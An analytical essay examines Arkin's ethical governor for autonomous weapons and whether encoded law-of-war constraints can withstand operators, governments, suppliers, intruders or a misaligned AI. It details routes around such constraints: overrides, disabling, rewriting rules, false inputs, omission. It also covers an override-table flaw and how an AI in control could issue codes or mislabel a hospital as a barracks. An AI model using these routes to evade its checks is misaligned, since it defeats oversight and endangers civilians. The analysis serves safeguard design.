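# Whether legal constraints built into weapons can withstand the people who operate them

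## What a built-in legal constraint is, and the claim made for it

A built-in legal constraint is software or hardware in a weapon that stops the weapon from breaking encoded rules. It can be called a "constraint layer" because it sits between the weapon's choice of a target and the firing mechanism. The idea matters most for autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has argued since 2007 that such weapons should have the law of war encoded in their software and hold fire when a rule forbids the attack.

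The US Army Research Office gave Arkin $300,000 over three years to develop the idea, after he proposed the project in 2006, according to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine. His final report to the Army, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (2009), describes an artificial "conscience" that limits a robot's actions according to the laws of war, rules of engagement and other requirements. Its central component, the ethical governor, checks each proposed lethal action before weapons can fire. Arkin's team ran the governor in simulation on an unmanned aircraft. Arkin could not say whether the Pentagon would ever use it, and told the magazine that researchers "get little or no feedback" after handing in a project.

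### The rules such a weapon would carry

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, governs conduct in armed conflict. Three of its rules apply to every attack. Distinction requires the parties to tell civilians from combatants at all times and to aim only at combatants, military objectives and civilians taking part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker expects it to cause incidental civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Precaution requires the attacker to take all feasible steps to spare civilians and their property.

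*Proportionality in Attack (Rule 14)* (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, 2012) classes proportionality as customary law in both civil wars and wars between states, so it binds even states that have not signed the relevant treaty. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) adds that incidental civilian harm is lawful only if the attacker both took the feasible precautions and did not expect excessive harm.

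Rules of engagement are orders from a state or commander that set when, where and against whom troops may use force, and they can change from mission to mission. The textbook chapter *Rules of Engagement* gives an early example, the order at Bunker Hill in 1775 to hold fire until the troops could see the whites of the enemy's eyes. No treaty required that order; an officer chose it for that day. The International Institute of Humanitarian Law, which publishes a handbook on the subject, ties such rules to political control over force and to national policy, so they are often stricter than the law, but they may not be looser. Under the US doctrine reproduced in *Basics of Law of Armed Conflict*, soldiers and Marines must comply with the law and with any further restrictions in their rules of engagement.

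No commander can repeal the ban on attacking civilians, so an engineer building a constraint layer might reasonably try to make that rule permanent. But rules of engagement are useless if nobody can change them. A weapon that carries both kinds of rule therefore needs a channel for loading new ones, and whoever controls that channel controls at least part of the constraint.

The law also puts duties on the people who fire weapons. The US Department of Defense (2020), in a legal overview for its forces, requires every servicemember to refuse clearly illegal orders to violate the law of war and to report potential violations. An autonomous weapon replaces a person who owes those duties, and Arkin's case depends on how well people perform them.

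### Arkin's comparison with human soldiers

In a 2008 newspaper interview quoted by the publisher of *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, Arkin hypothesized that "intelligent robots can behave more ethically in the battlefield than humans currently can." He expects a machine to behave better than a soldier would in similar circumstances, though not perfectly, and he thinks this improvement would still save civilian lives.

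Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, gives six reasons. A robot has no need to protect itself, so it can wait when a target's identity is uncertain, where a frightened soldier might shoot first. Designers can leave out emotions that impair human judgment, such as fear and anger. A robot need not be prone to "scenario fulfillment", the habit under stress of fitting new information into a story one already believes. Arkin cites this habit as a partial cause of the US cruiser Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Future sensors, including radars that see through walls, should observe a battlefield better than human eyes. Computers can combine information from many sources faster than a person can. A robot working alongside soldiers could also monitor everyone's conduct and report infractions, and Arkin suspects that its presence alone might improve behaviour.

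These are mostly forecasts about machines that did not exist when he wrote. He had data for the human half of the comparison from a survey of American troops in Iraq, *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) IV Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07* (Office of the U.S. Army Surgeon General, 2006). *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released* (Harben, 2007) reports that the team questioned 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines and also held focus groups. It was the fourth such survey of the war, and the first to include Marines and to ask about battlefield ethics. The team did its fieldwork from 28 August to 3 October 2006.

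About 10 percent of respondents reported that they had mistreated noncombatants, meaning that they had needlessly damaged Iraqi property or hit or kicked someone. Seventeen percent agreed that troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents. Just under 10 percent said that their unit modified the rules of engagement to accomplish the mission. On other questions Arkin gives the two services separately:

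| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that noncombatants deserve dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade who injured or killed an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
| Would report a comrade for needlessly damaging private property | 43% | 30% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

The Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health* reports that 41 percent of soldiers and 44 percent of Marines would have allowed torture to save a comrade's life. As Arkin's argument would predict, soldiers with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to report mistreating noncombatants, as were those with heavy combat exposure or a positive screen for mental health problems.

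HuffPost reported that officials said they had picked the units with the most combat exposure, so the sample does not represent all American troops in Iraq. The published figures also differ. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) puts the share of soldiers willing to report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant at 44 percent, while Arkin's figure implies 55 percent. For needless destruction of property, the paper gives 31 percent, compared with Arkin's 43 percent. In both versions, a large share of soldiers would not commit to reporting a comrade even for a killing.

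Major General Gale Pollock, then acting Army surgeon general, defended the troops when the survey came out. She argued that men and women who had watched friends die would naturally have such thoughts, and that good leadership had kept them from acting on those thoughts (Wood, 2007, *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*). That is a fair reply on torture, where the survey asked only for opinions, but it does not fit the one in ten who reported actual mistreatment.

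Arkin concluded that it seems unrealistic to expect normal human beings to keep to the laws of war amid the horror of battle, even with training. Warner and colleagues, however, assessed a training programme in an Army brigade of about 3,500 in Iraq, in which officers and sergeants led their own subordinates through 60 to 90 minutes of discussion built around clips from war films. Of 397 soldiers surveyed before the training, 13.6 percent admitted to needless destruction of property, compared with 5.0 percent of 421 surveyed some three months after it. Willingness to report a comrade for mistreating a noncombatant rose from 36.0 to 58.9 percent. The study had no randomised control group and relied on self-reports, so it cannot prove that the training caused the change. It does suggest that human conduct is a good deal more adjustable than Arkin allows, which raises the standard a robot would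 have to meet. Nobody had comparable data on robots, so the survey could show that soldiers fall short but not that a machine would do better.

Some troops in the survey said that their units modified the rules of engagement to get the job done. The share who said so fell from 6.6 to 4.5 percent after training, a difference that chance could explain. Troops who modify the rules they are given have much the same motive to modify a legal constraint built into their weapons.

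Some of the causes of war crimes that Arkin lists originate higher in the chain of command. They include pressure from outside the unit to produce a high body count, and he cites a finding that American combat commanders in Vietnam regarded the laws of war as "unnecessary" and "unrealistic". His reasons why armies kill civilians include revenge and recklessness, but also genocide, collective punishment and strategic usefulness. He remarks that such thinking is alien to artificial intelligence. That may be true, but several of these reasons are policies, and a machine that feels no hatred can still carry out a policy motivated by hatred. Removing fear and anger from the shooter therefore addresses only the crimes that originate with the shooter.

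### Accuracy, persistence and authority

Three questions about constraint layers are easily confused. The first is accuracy, or whether the machine applies the rules correctly. Arkin himself called the remaining problems "daunting", among them turning treaties into something a computer can reason with and telling combatants from noncombatants, and he thought it too early to know whether the venture would succeed. The second is persistence, or whether the rules stay in place when someone wants them removed. The third is authority, or who should be able to change them. What follows deals with persistence and authority. It discusses accuracy only where it affects removal, for instance because users have a legitimate reason to remove a constraint that blocks lawful shots.

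Even a perfectly accurate constraint protects civilians only while it is switched on, and that is up to the sergeant if any sergeant can switch it off. A constraint that nobody can change would avoid this problem, but it would also preserve its programmers' mistakes and any rules that have since gone out of date.

Official readings of the law go out of date. Until July 2023, the Pentagon's manual on the law of war held that customary law contained no legal presumption of civilian status. The update announced in *Defense Department Updates Its Law of War Manual* instead requires commanders to presume that a person or object is civilian unless the available information indicates a military objective. A weapon programmed to the earlier edition would have needed new software. Not all lawyers welcomed the change. *DoD's law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters* (2023)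 defends the old position, including the manual's former warning that a presumption would likely increase the danger to civilians. Somebody must therefore be able to edit a weapon's rules, but competent people will disagree about which edits are improvements, and a government could use the same access to weaken the rules.

The content of the rules was disputed from the start. *Implementation of ethical controls on robots*, a response to Arkin's first report on the governor, objected that a weapon governed by the laws of war might be too permissive, since in modern conflicts a lawful strike can still do political damage. Rules of engagement exist partly to deal with that problem, so whoever writes them again decides how permissive the weapon is.

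In Arkin's online survey, which closed in October 2007, 59 percent of participants said that an autonomous robot should have a right to refuse an order it finds unethical. He took this as an admission that ethical behaviour in a robot may matter more than human control over it. The typical respondent was a young, educated Western man who liked robots, so the figure is weak evidence of what the public at large thinks. American participants were less willing than others to grant the right.

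### Whom the constraint has to withstand

Whether a constraint persists depends on who is working against it, because the parties differ in what they can access. The crew directs the weapon in action and may want to take a particular shot that the constraint blocks. A commander sets the mission, the targets and the rules of engagement. A government owns the weapon, employs or hires the engineers who maintain it, and decides how its forces interpret the law. All three are operators in a broad sense, though their powers differ greatly. The supplier, meaning the company or foreign state that made the weapon or its software, may keep some control after the sale. An intruder is an outsider who breaks into the system, such as an enemy's hacker. An AI system may also control the weapon, and it may be misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers and users did not intend.

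Someone might order a drone to strike a hospital even though its software is designed to block such strikes. The law of war specifically protects medical facilities, but they can lose that protection if someone uses them for what the ICRC and other lawyers call "acts harmful to the enemy".

If the operator is a gunner who lost a friend an hour ago, the constraint may well hold. The drone checks the coordinates against its list of protected sites and does not release the weapon, and the gunner cannot edit the list. This is close to the case Arkin had in mind, although his design lets two people authorise a shot that the governor has blocked, so the gunner could override the constraint with the help of a second angry gunner.

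A commander can enter a report that enemy fighters are shooting from the hospital roof. If the report is false and the drone cannot check it independently, the software finds that the building has lost its protection and permits the strike, with the rule still in place and working as written. A government does not need a false report, because it can order its engineers to take hospitals off the list of protected sites in the next software version. If only the supplier can approve new software, the government might need its help, and the supplier could block the change or make a similar one for its own reasons. A lock on the gunner's console does not stop an intruder who enters through the maintenance network. And if an AI system both plans the strike and writes the target description that the constraint checks, the hospital may already be labelled as a barracks when the check runs.

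## How Arkin's ethical governor works and who can override it

Researchers generally credit Arkin's group with the first working program that reasoned explicitly about ethics, as Dennis and Fisher (2018) note in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*. The 2009 prototype ran in MissionLab, the group's own software for planning and simulating robot missions. It included both the ethical governor and a responsibility advisor, which is a set of screens that shows people what they are authorising and handles any attempt to overrule the governor.

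Arkin's group tested both components on the same real event. In 2006 a photograph emerged of Taliban fighters standing in rows in Afghanistan. According to CBS News, the US military said it had considered attacking but determined that the fighters were in a cemetery and probably holding a funeral. NBC News claimed that Army officers had wanted to use a Predator drone's missiles but that the rules of engagement stopped them. Arkin's group turned the episode into a scenario called "Taliban Muster in Cemetery", in which an autonomous aircraft decides whether to attack.

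### From sensor data to a list of facts

The governor sits between the robot's control software and the hardware that releases weapons. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (2012), call it a "bolt-on component" and name it after James Watt's governor, which kept steam engines within safe limits.

Formally, the governor must ensure that no response the robot carries out, ρ, belongs to P<sub>unethical</sub>, the set of all unethical lethal responses. If the control software proposes a response in that set, the governor replaces it with an acceptable alternative or with the null response, ø, which means that the robot does not attack.

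In the cemetery scenario, the control software proposes an attack on any enemy it has identified. The programmers chose this aggressive default so that the governor would have attacks to stop.

The governor reasons in logic, so it first needs the situation as a list of statements. The design supposes that the aircraft's sensors sort each object they detect into a class, such as combatant or noncombatant, and attach a number for how certain the classification is. Someone sets the minimum certainty for each class before the mission. A module called the evidence generator then writes down what holds at that moment. Over the cemetery it produces four relevant statements:

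- the aircraft has identified the target with enough certainty;
- the target is a muster, or gathering of troops;
- the target is inside the kill zone, the area in which the mission permits firing;
- the target is close to a cultural landmark.

The governor rebuilds this list each time it receives a proposed action, so its decision can change during a mission as people and vehicles move.

Dennis and Fisher point out that the case studies supply this target information up front, so the simulations did not need a real camera to obtain it. In 2012 Arkin and colleagues conceded that accurate target identification was beyond the state of the art in most situations. The cemetery scenario therefore tests whether the governor produces the right verdict from correct facts, but it does not measure how often a real aircraft's information would be correct.

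### Prohibitions, obligations and the flag on each rule

Each rule in the governor is a small record, which Arkin's group calls a constraint. The one that matters over the cemetery looks like this:

| Field | Entry for the cemetery rule |
|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition |
| Origin | Laws of war |
| Brief description | Cultural Proximity Prohibition |
| Full description | Text explaining the ban on attacking cultural property |
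| Activity | Active |
| Logical form | TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark |

Each constraint also has a classification, such as proportionality or military necessity, which only helps the software sort the rules. The two descriptions are for human readers, while the governor uses the logical form and treats the prohibition as violated whenever both statements in it are true.

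The activity field is the most important in the table for persistence, because the governor retrieves only active constraints and an inactive one has no effect on its decision. Planners can use the field to select the rules of engagement a mission needs from a larger stock, and the designers also meant it to mark operator overrides. The cemetery rule can therefore remain in the database, complete and correctly worded, without protecting anyone.

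The governor stores constraints in two kinds of memory. Long-term memory holds the law of war and other rules that apply to every mission, and the design requires two people's permission to change it. Short-term memory holds the rules of engagement for the current mission, which are routinely replaced when the mission changes. The prototype files the cemetery rule under the law of war, whereas NBC's account of the real event attributed it to the rules of engagement. This classification affects how easily the rule can be changed.

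Constraints come in two types. A prohibition forbids lethal force under stated conditions. An obligation, which comes from the rules of engagement, requires it, for example by stating that the aircraft must engage enemy convoys. The governor combines them as follows:

*Lethal force passes this test only if every active prohibition is false and at least one active obligation is true.*

So even when no rule protects a target, the robot may not attack it until ordered to. In a chapter for UNODA (2017), the UN's disarmament office, Arkin writes that the obligation has to come from a human commander. In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (2009), Arkin, Wagner and Duncan wanted this second requirement partly because it means there is an order on file if the robot fires, which makes responsibility easier to assign.

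Over the cemetery, one constraint requires the aircraft to attack the fighters and another prohibits attacks near a cultural landmark. The prohibition takes precedence, so the governor sends a suppression message to the module that controls access to the weapons. The aircraft resumes its mission, and the human commander learns which constraint blocked the attack.

The two halves of the test respond differently to tampering, although Arkin's group does not discuss this. If someone deletes every obligation, the aircraft has no orders to fire and cannot fire at all. But deleting the prohibitions, which encode the law, makes that half of the test pass automatically, because no prohibition is left to block firing.

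### Choosing the weapon and estimating the damage

An attack that passes the test still has to be proportionate. The governor starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target and searches the positions from which the aircraft could release it. It discards any position that would violate a prohibition and estimates the casualties and structural damage for the rest. If even the least harmful position would cause too much harm relative to the target's importance, the governor moves to a less effective weapon and searches again. If no weapon has an acceptable release position, it blocks the attack.

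The simulated aircraft carried weapons with invented statistics. Against a small convoy, a 500-pound guided bomb had a 90 percent chance of success and could harm noncombatants within 2,000 feet. A Hellfire missile had a 20 percent chance and a radius of 20 feet, and the chain gun had a 2 percent chance and a radius of one foot.

The amount of collateral damage the prototype tolerates depends on a military necessity score from 1 to 5. It tolerates none at level 1, a low amount at level 2, a medium amount at levels 3 and 4, and a high amount at level 5. These thresholds were also invented for the demonstration. Arkin says in an interview with Weng (2017), in *Technical challenges in machine ethics*, that a human assigns the necessity of a target.

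Another simulation shows how much depends on that score. The aircraft finds an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. The governor rejects one bomb release because it would damage the hospital. It also finds a release position that spares the apartment building but may kill the people in the taxi. A prohibition protected the hospital, but only the convoy's low necessity score protected the apartment building. A commander who entered 5 instead of 2 would have removed most of the building's protection without changing any rules.

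The governor sets a variable called permission-to-fire to true when all the checks pass. If any check fails, the variable stays false and the weapons stay locked. An override changes this same variable.

The group added a further lock for cases in which the damage estimate turns out to be wrong. After each attack, a component called the ethical adaptor compares the actual damage with the forecast and adds to a running score that the group calls guilt, though it is only a number. In one simulation the aircraft bombed a target, expecting no civilian harm, and killed two noncombatants and badly damaged a civilian building. The adaptor calculated the score as follows:

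*0.75 × [(2 × 1) + (1 × 50) + (1 × 25)] = 57.75*

The 2 is one point for each of the two noncombatants killed. The 50 is a penalty for causing more casualties than the target's importance allowed, and the 25 is a penalty for causing more structural damage than it allowed. The factor of 0.75 reflects a mission of middling importance. A more important mission would get a lower factor, so the same harm would add less guilt. As the score rises, the adaptor disables the most destructive weapons first. At the maximum, set at 100 in this run, it disables every weapon until people have reviewed the mission.

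The designer picked the weights arbitrarily, and Arkin and colleagues say that nobody should use them on a real mission. They also write that operators may be able to override the lock if they explicitly take responsibility and submit to an external review afterwards. This override matters more than the weights for whether the constraint lasts. The designer or commander also sets the maximum.

Arkin told Weng that the prototype was "not intended to be fielded" and that the project ended around 2010. He also said such systems should handle only narrow tasks, like clearing a building, and only in high-intensity fighting or wars between states. The cemetery is an odd test case by that standard, because the fighters there were insurgents.

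### What the operator reads and signs

The responsibility advisor operates mainly before the mission. To send out the aircraft, an operator first enters their name, military ID number and the date of their latest training. The software checks these against a server, which in the prototype was a stand-in for the US military's information network. The operator then picks a mission from a list that a commander has already approved.

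Next, the advisor displays the mission's obligations one at a time. The operator must accept each one, after which the advisor shows related cases from the news and the law that applied to them. In the cemetery scenario, the operator learns that the mission requires attacks on enemy gatherings but forbids them near cultural property. The advisor then shows any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training. On the last screen, the operator types his or her name to accept responsibility for the mission, and the advisor passes the rules to the governor.

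The operator thus sees every obligation but only some of the prohibitions, because the design assumes that training has covered the rest. Under the written design, the operator must be told of any change to the permanent rules, which would include a deletion, and must accept it in writing. But the prototype's screens list prohibitions that someone has changed or added, so a deleted rule could not appear unless the advisor also keeps a copy of the old list.

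The group tested the advisor by having one experimenter pose as an inexperienced user. The advisor displayed the correct rules for both the cemetery scenario and a second one based on video of an American Apache helicopter. In the video, the crew fires on three insurgents who are planting a bomb, killing two and wounding one, and the pilot is then told to kill the wounded man. For this scenario, the advisor displayed the protections owed to prisoners and the wounded.

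Displaying the law achieves little in a case like that, because the pilot was carrying out an instruction and nothing in the scenario suggests he didn't know the law. The 2009 paper offers no evidence that people who use the advisor obey the law more often than people who do not, since the group was still running experiments on that question. The screens would, however, make it hard for an operator to claim afterwards that nobody had explained the rules.

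### A robot that refuses orders, until two people insist

Arkin and colleagues give "an unequivocal yes" to the question of whether a lethal autonomous robot has a right, or even a responsibility, to refuse an unethical order. They base this on the principle that members of the armed forces must obey only lawful orders, and Arkin's own survey respondents mostly agreed.

Yet the same paper describes how people can make the robot fire anyway. In the paper's account, once someone overrides the governor, the robot is no longer autonomous. It becomes an extension of the soldier, like a rifle, and the people who ordered the override accept all responsibility for what follows. The robot can therefore refuse to fire only in its autonomous mode, and people can take it out of that mode.

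They justify allowing this by drawing on Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars*. Walzer distinguishes armies that ignore the laws of war when it seems useful, armies that let them erode because their cause feels urgent, armies that keep them whatever the consequences, and armies that break them only in the face of imminent catastrophe. Arkin and colleagues want the robot itself to keep the laws whatever the consequences, but would potentially let humans break them to avert a catastrophe.

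The override mechanism checks who is asking and whether they have read the warnings, but it cannot detect whether a catastrophe is at hand. Two officers who want to bomb a funeral because it is a convenient target would go through the same procedure as two officers trying to save a city.

### The override table

The prototype's design combines the governor's verdict with the operator's override using an exclusive OR, a logical operation that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. An override therefore reverses whatever the governor decided.

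| Governor's verdict | Operator's override | Final permission | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| False (do not fire) | False (none) | False | The weapon cannot fire |
| False (do not fire) | True | True | The operator forces the weapon to fire |
| True (may fire) | False (none) | True | The robot carries out its obligation to fire |
| True (may fire) | True | False | The operator stops the weapon |

A single operator can stop the weapon immediately from the console, without first explaining why. In Communications of the ACM, Arkin compares this to a big red button that says "don't shoot".

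Forcing the weapon to fire takes two people, each with a separate code. This resembles the divided codes used for nuclear weapons, and the paper adapts it from an existing safety rule for unmanned systems. The robot must receive two independent, validated messages in the right order from two authorised sources, and neither message should originate on the platform that launches the weapon. Ideally, the two people are the operator and the operator's immediate superior, but the paper leaves that choice to whoever writes the procedure. If an army required this pairing, a gunner could not simply recruit the gunner at the next console.

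Before the override takes effect, the screen lists each constraint the shot would violate and explains why, along with any expert opinions on similar cases. The operator can ask for more detail, down to the text of the law, and has to tick off each violation separately. At the moment of firing, the system should warn the operator again and require a second pull of the trigger. It should also warn if no obligation calls for the shot, because an override can permit shots that were never ordered as well as shots that the law forbids.

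The system then records the override and reports it to legal counsel in the US military and to "International Authorities", which the paper does not name. Arkin told the magazine that he hoped the report to military lawyers would discourage illegal attacks. It might, if the people at the console expect the lawyers to act on it. But the system sends the report after the override has gone through, so the lawyers can only investigate the strike on the cemetery afterwards. A commander who has cleared the strike with those lawyers in advance has little to fear from the report they receive. The report to international authorities would be harder to control, which is also a reason to doubt that a government would agree to send it.

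Arkin and his coauthors write that using the override to force the weapon to fire is "generally not recommended" and that it "may be wise to omit it entirely" from the design, so that operators have no opportunity to violate the laws of war. Without that override, the system could err only by holding fire.

That option deserves more attention than the two sentences it gets. Leaving out the forced shot would harm an army in the rare case where the governor wrongly blocks a lawful shot that is urgently needed, and the simulations don't show how rare that case would be. It would also remove an official way for the crew and their immediate superior to get around the law. It would not affect anyone who can edit the rules, because they can change the governor's verdict and so don't need to override it.

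### When "stop" turns into "fire"

Read literally, the table also gives the override the same value, true, whether the operator is stopping the weapon or forcing it to fire. Its effect therefore depends entirely on the governor's verdict at that moment, a consequence Arkin and colleagues do not mention.

Suppose the aircraft has found an enemy convoy on an open road. The governor permits an attack, but the operator has doubts and presses the red button. The verdict and the override are both true, so the final permission is false and the weapon stays locked. The convoy then drives on and parks beside a hospital, and the governor changes its verdict to false. If the operator's override is still on, exactly one of the two inputs is true, so the final permission becomes true. The override that the operator used to prevent an attack has now unlocked the weapon next to a hospital, without a second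 person's approval.

The paper's separate authorisations would have to prevent this. The software would need to record whether an override was an order to stop or to fire, and to keep a one-person stop from counting as a two-person release. Using two switches, with the stop switch always taking priority, would be simpler. The authors required two people for a forced shot, so they plainly did not intend the hospital case, and they offered the prototype only as a proof of concept. But an engineer who implemented the table and left the authorisation procedure to the user manual would build a dangerous weapon.

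A similar gap affects forced shots. In the text, the operator sets aside particular constraints one by one, but in the table, the override reverses the whole verdict. The difference would matter if two officers approved an attack near the cemetery and an ambulance then drove into the blast area. If they had set aside only the cemetery rule, the rule protecting medical vehicles would still block the shot. If they had reversed the whole verdict, it would not, because the governor's verdict was already false and the override would still reverse it. In the paper, the system is still supposed to monitor and report violations during an override, so the officers might see a new warning, but they would have to stop the attack themselves.

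### What the design takes on trust

Most of the safeguards apply to the operator at the console, and the design largely relies on the people behind that operator to act in good faith.

Before the governor is fielded, someone writes the rules of engagement and someone else translates them into logic. Arkin and colleagues say that "great responsibility" will rest on both, and they ask for the rules to be verified and tested before use. Dennis and Fisher note that errors can occur at both stages, since a rule can fail to express what its writers value and a programmer can encode a good rule badly. Testing can find such mistakes, but it is less useful against a rule-writer who deliberately leaves out the cemetery, because the software will still match its specification.

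The design's one advantage here is that its rules are explicit statements a person can read, so an inspector who opened the file could see that a prohibition was missing or inactive. The group also kept machine learning out of the rules' operation during missions, partly because of Andreas Matthias's worry that operators cannot fairly be held responsible for machines whose behaviour they cannot predict. However, the design does not specify who would inspect the file or whom they would work for.

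Commanders also approve the list of missions and issue the orders that become obligations. People under their authority set how certain the aircraft must be before it treats someone as a combatant, and score the importance of each target. A superior is also the preferred holder of the second code. In the Apache video, someone instructed the pilot to kill a wounded man. If that person was the pilot's superior, the two-person rule would have given the codes to the two people already involved. The rule is a good defence against one person acting alone, but it offers little protection when both code-holders have received the same order from above.

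The people who maintain the software get the least attention in the paper. It lists four levels at which someone accepts responsibility: authorising a mission, overriding the governor, writing the constraints, and verifying that only military personnel are in charge. None of these deals specifically with the technicians who install updates. The two-person check on changes to the permanent rules is also software, as are the warning screens and the message to the lawyers. A technician with access to the code could remove the check, edit the cemetery rule and disable the message in one update, and the operator would still see the same screens as before.

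## Five ways a constraint can stop working

A technician who edits the cemetery rule is using one of five routes around a constraint layer:

- override, in which someone makes the weapon fire against the constraint's verdict through a channel the designers provided;
- switching off, in which someone stops the layer, or one of its rules, from running;
- rewriting, in which someone changes the rules or the numbers in them so that they permit what they used to forbid;
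- false inputs, in which someone gives the layer wrong facts, for instance by labelling civilians as combatants;
- omission, in which someone builds or buys the weapon without the layer.

Any of these could end with a missile hitting the funeral in Arkin's scenario, but they require different kinds of access and would leave different evidence for investigators.

### Override and switching off

An override takes no technical skill, because the designers built it into the system. Arkin's version requires two people with codes, so the likely users are a crew member and a superior, or a commander who can order both of them to act. An intruder would have to steal both codes. An override also leaves the clearest trace, because the system records it and the constraints that the shot violated. It doesn't change the rules, which apply to the cemetery again on the next flight.

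Switching the layer off requires maintenance access, which technicians have and gunners usually don't, and it lasts until someone switches the layer back on. A government or commander can order technicians to do it, a supplier that services the weapon may be able to do it alone, and an intruder might do it through the maintenance network. Because Arkin's group designed the governor as a bolt-on component, the rest of the robot can still find targets and propose attacks without it.

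How much the switch achieves depends on what the weapon does when it receives no signal from the layer. Under Arkin's rule, permission to fire stays false until every check passes, so disabling the governor should leave the weapon unable to shoot, and a saboteur would also have to forge the permission. If the layer only sends a signal to stop bad shots, the weapon can fire whenever that signal is missing. Arkin's arrangement is safer, but it means that damage to the governor in battle disarms the aircraft.

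Switching off the whole layer leaves a gap in the records, because the layer writes no log when it isn't running. An inspector could easily miss a single rule marked inactive, because the log continues and the rule's wording still matches the approved copy. To catch the change, the inspector would have to compare the activity flags as well as the wording.

### False inputs

A constraint layer applies its rules to a description of the world, so a person who controls the description can get around the rules without changing them. If someone deletes the cemetery from the map, the governor detects no landmark near the target and therefore no violation.

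Spiegel (2024) points out in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* that somebody or something must classify the people in view before Arkin's governor can apply any coded rule to them. This is exceedingly hard in wars where fighters may not wear uniforms. Research on this step lagged behind research on the rules. Dennis and Fisher found that the case studies for several ethical reasoning systems, including Arkin's, either used very simple methods to turn raw data into facts or relied on an "oracle", a source of facts whose output the software accepted without checking. They called the area particularly under-explored.

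Many people can give the weapon false information. Intelligence staff write target reports, commanders approve target lists, and a supplier may provide the maps. An intruder can tamper with any of these without breaking into the weapon, and an enemy can deceive its sensors from outside. But enemy fighters would usually want to look like civilians, which makes the weapon hold fire.

This failure leaves little trace because the log shows an ordinary, permitted attack. Dennis and Fisher mention a proposal for an "ethical black box", a recorder that would let investigators reconstruct a robot's decision after something goes wrong. In the cemetery case, the recorder would show that the governor received no report of a landmark. Investigators would need other evidence, such as satellite photographs, to establish that the information was wrong, and further evidence to establish that someone knew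 it was wrong.

Inputs can also be wrong without anyone lying. Human Rights Watch (2024) criticised Israeli military tools that used cell-tower signals from mobile phones to estimate how many civilians remained in parts of Gaza. People without electricity could not charge their phones, and the fighting had badly damaged the phone network. A commander could therefore conclude that an area was nearly empty when it was full of people whose phones were dead. A constraint layer that took its civilian count from such a tool would permit the same strike. Its log would look the same whether the operators had made an honest error or had accepted a low count because it suited them.

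### Weapons that never had the constraint

Omission means using a weapon built without the constraint, so it requires no access to a constrained one. A government can leave the constraint layer out of its specification, and a supplier can sell a version without it. A commander who has both kinds of drone only has to change the flight roster to send the unconstrained one to the cemetery.

A decision to do without the constraint layer leaves no trace in the weapon, because there is no log to read and no earlier version to compare. The evidence is in contracts, design documents and flight assignments. Armies have always used weapons without such a layer, so its absence is weak evidence of anyone's intentions.

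### Which adversary can use which route

The table below assumes a well-built weapon, one that requires two codes for a forced shot, accepts only authorised software, and cannot fire without the layer's permission. The entries are judgements about what each party could ordinarily do.

| Adversary | Override | Switching off | Rewriting | False inputs | Omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crew | With a second code-holder | Only with maintenance access | No | Partly, by misreporting what they see | No |
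| Commander | Yes, by holding a code or ordering those who do | By ordering technicians to do it | Mission rules and thresholds, but not permanent rules | Yes, through reports and target lists | By choosing another weapon |
| Government | Yes, by order | Yes, unless the supplier controls the software | Yes, unless the supplier controls the software | Yes | Yes |
| Supplier | Only if it keeps codes or remote control | If it services or updates the weapon | If it approves updates | If it provides maps or other data | Yes, by selling a version without the layer |
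| Intruder | With two stolen codes | With maintenance access | If the weapon accepts a forged update | Yes, through any data source it can reach | No |
| AI system in control | If it can obtain or issue the codes | If it can change its own software | If it can change its own software | Yes, if it writes the target description | Only if it helps to design the weapon |

A constraint layer works best against the crew that fires the weapon, because the crew has the fewest ways around it. A government that controls its own software can use every route. Everyone in the table has at least some ability to supply false inputs, which is a good reason to check important facts against a second source that the person reporting them does not control.

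### Why designers cannot remove the update channel

Designers can partly counter most of these routes. They can leave out the option to force a shot, as Arkin's group suggested, make the weapon useless when the constraint layer is off, and cross-check the inputs. They cannot do much about omission, but it does not affect weapons that already carry the constraint. Rewriting the constraint is harder to prevent because the weapon has to accept new rules of engagement, new readings of the law and corrections of its programmers' mistakes.

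The usual protection for an update channel is a digital signature. The approving office signs each file with a secret key, and the weapon rejects any file without a valid signature. This is a strong defence against the crew and an intruder who does not have the key. But a signature only proves who approved the file and that nobody has altered it since, not that the new rule is lawful.

Changing the certainty required before an attack shows the difficulty. Suppose Arkin's aircraft classifies 100 people as combatants with a certainty of 0.95 and another 100 with a certainty of 0.75. If the scores are accurate, about 5 people in the first group and about 25 in the second are civilians.

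| Minimum certainty | People the aircraft may treat as combatants | Civilians among them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | About 5 |
| 0.7 | 200 | About 30 |

Lowering the minimum confidence score from 0.9 to 0.7 doubles the number of targets and multiplies the number of misidentified civilians by six. All the prohibitions remain in place, including the ban on attacking civilians.

There could be good reasons for the change. A new camera might give lower scores for the same evidence, so that 0.7 on the new scale means what 0.9 meant on the old one. Or the mission might move from a city to an area of sea that patrols have confirmed is free of civilian ships. But a commander who has run out of targets might also ask for 0.7. In all three cases, the update file would contain the same number and a valid signature from the same office. Whether the change is lawful depends on the camera, the place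 or the motive, and the file records none of these. The designers could require the file to state a reason, but the weapon would then depend on that statement being true, so false inputs could again defeat the constraint.

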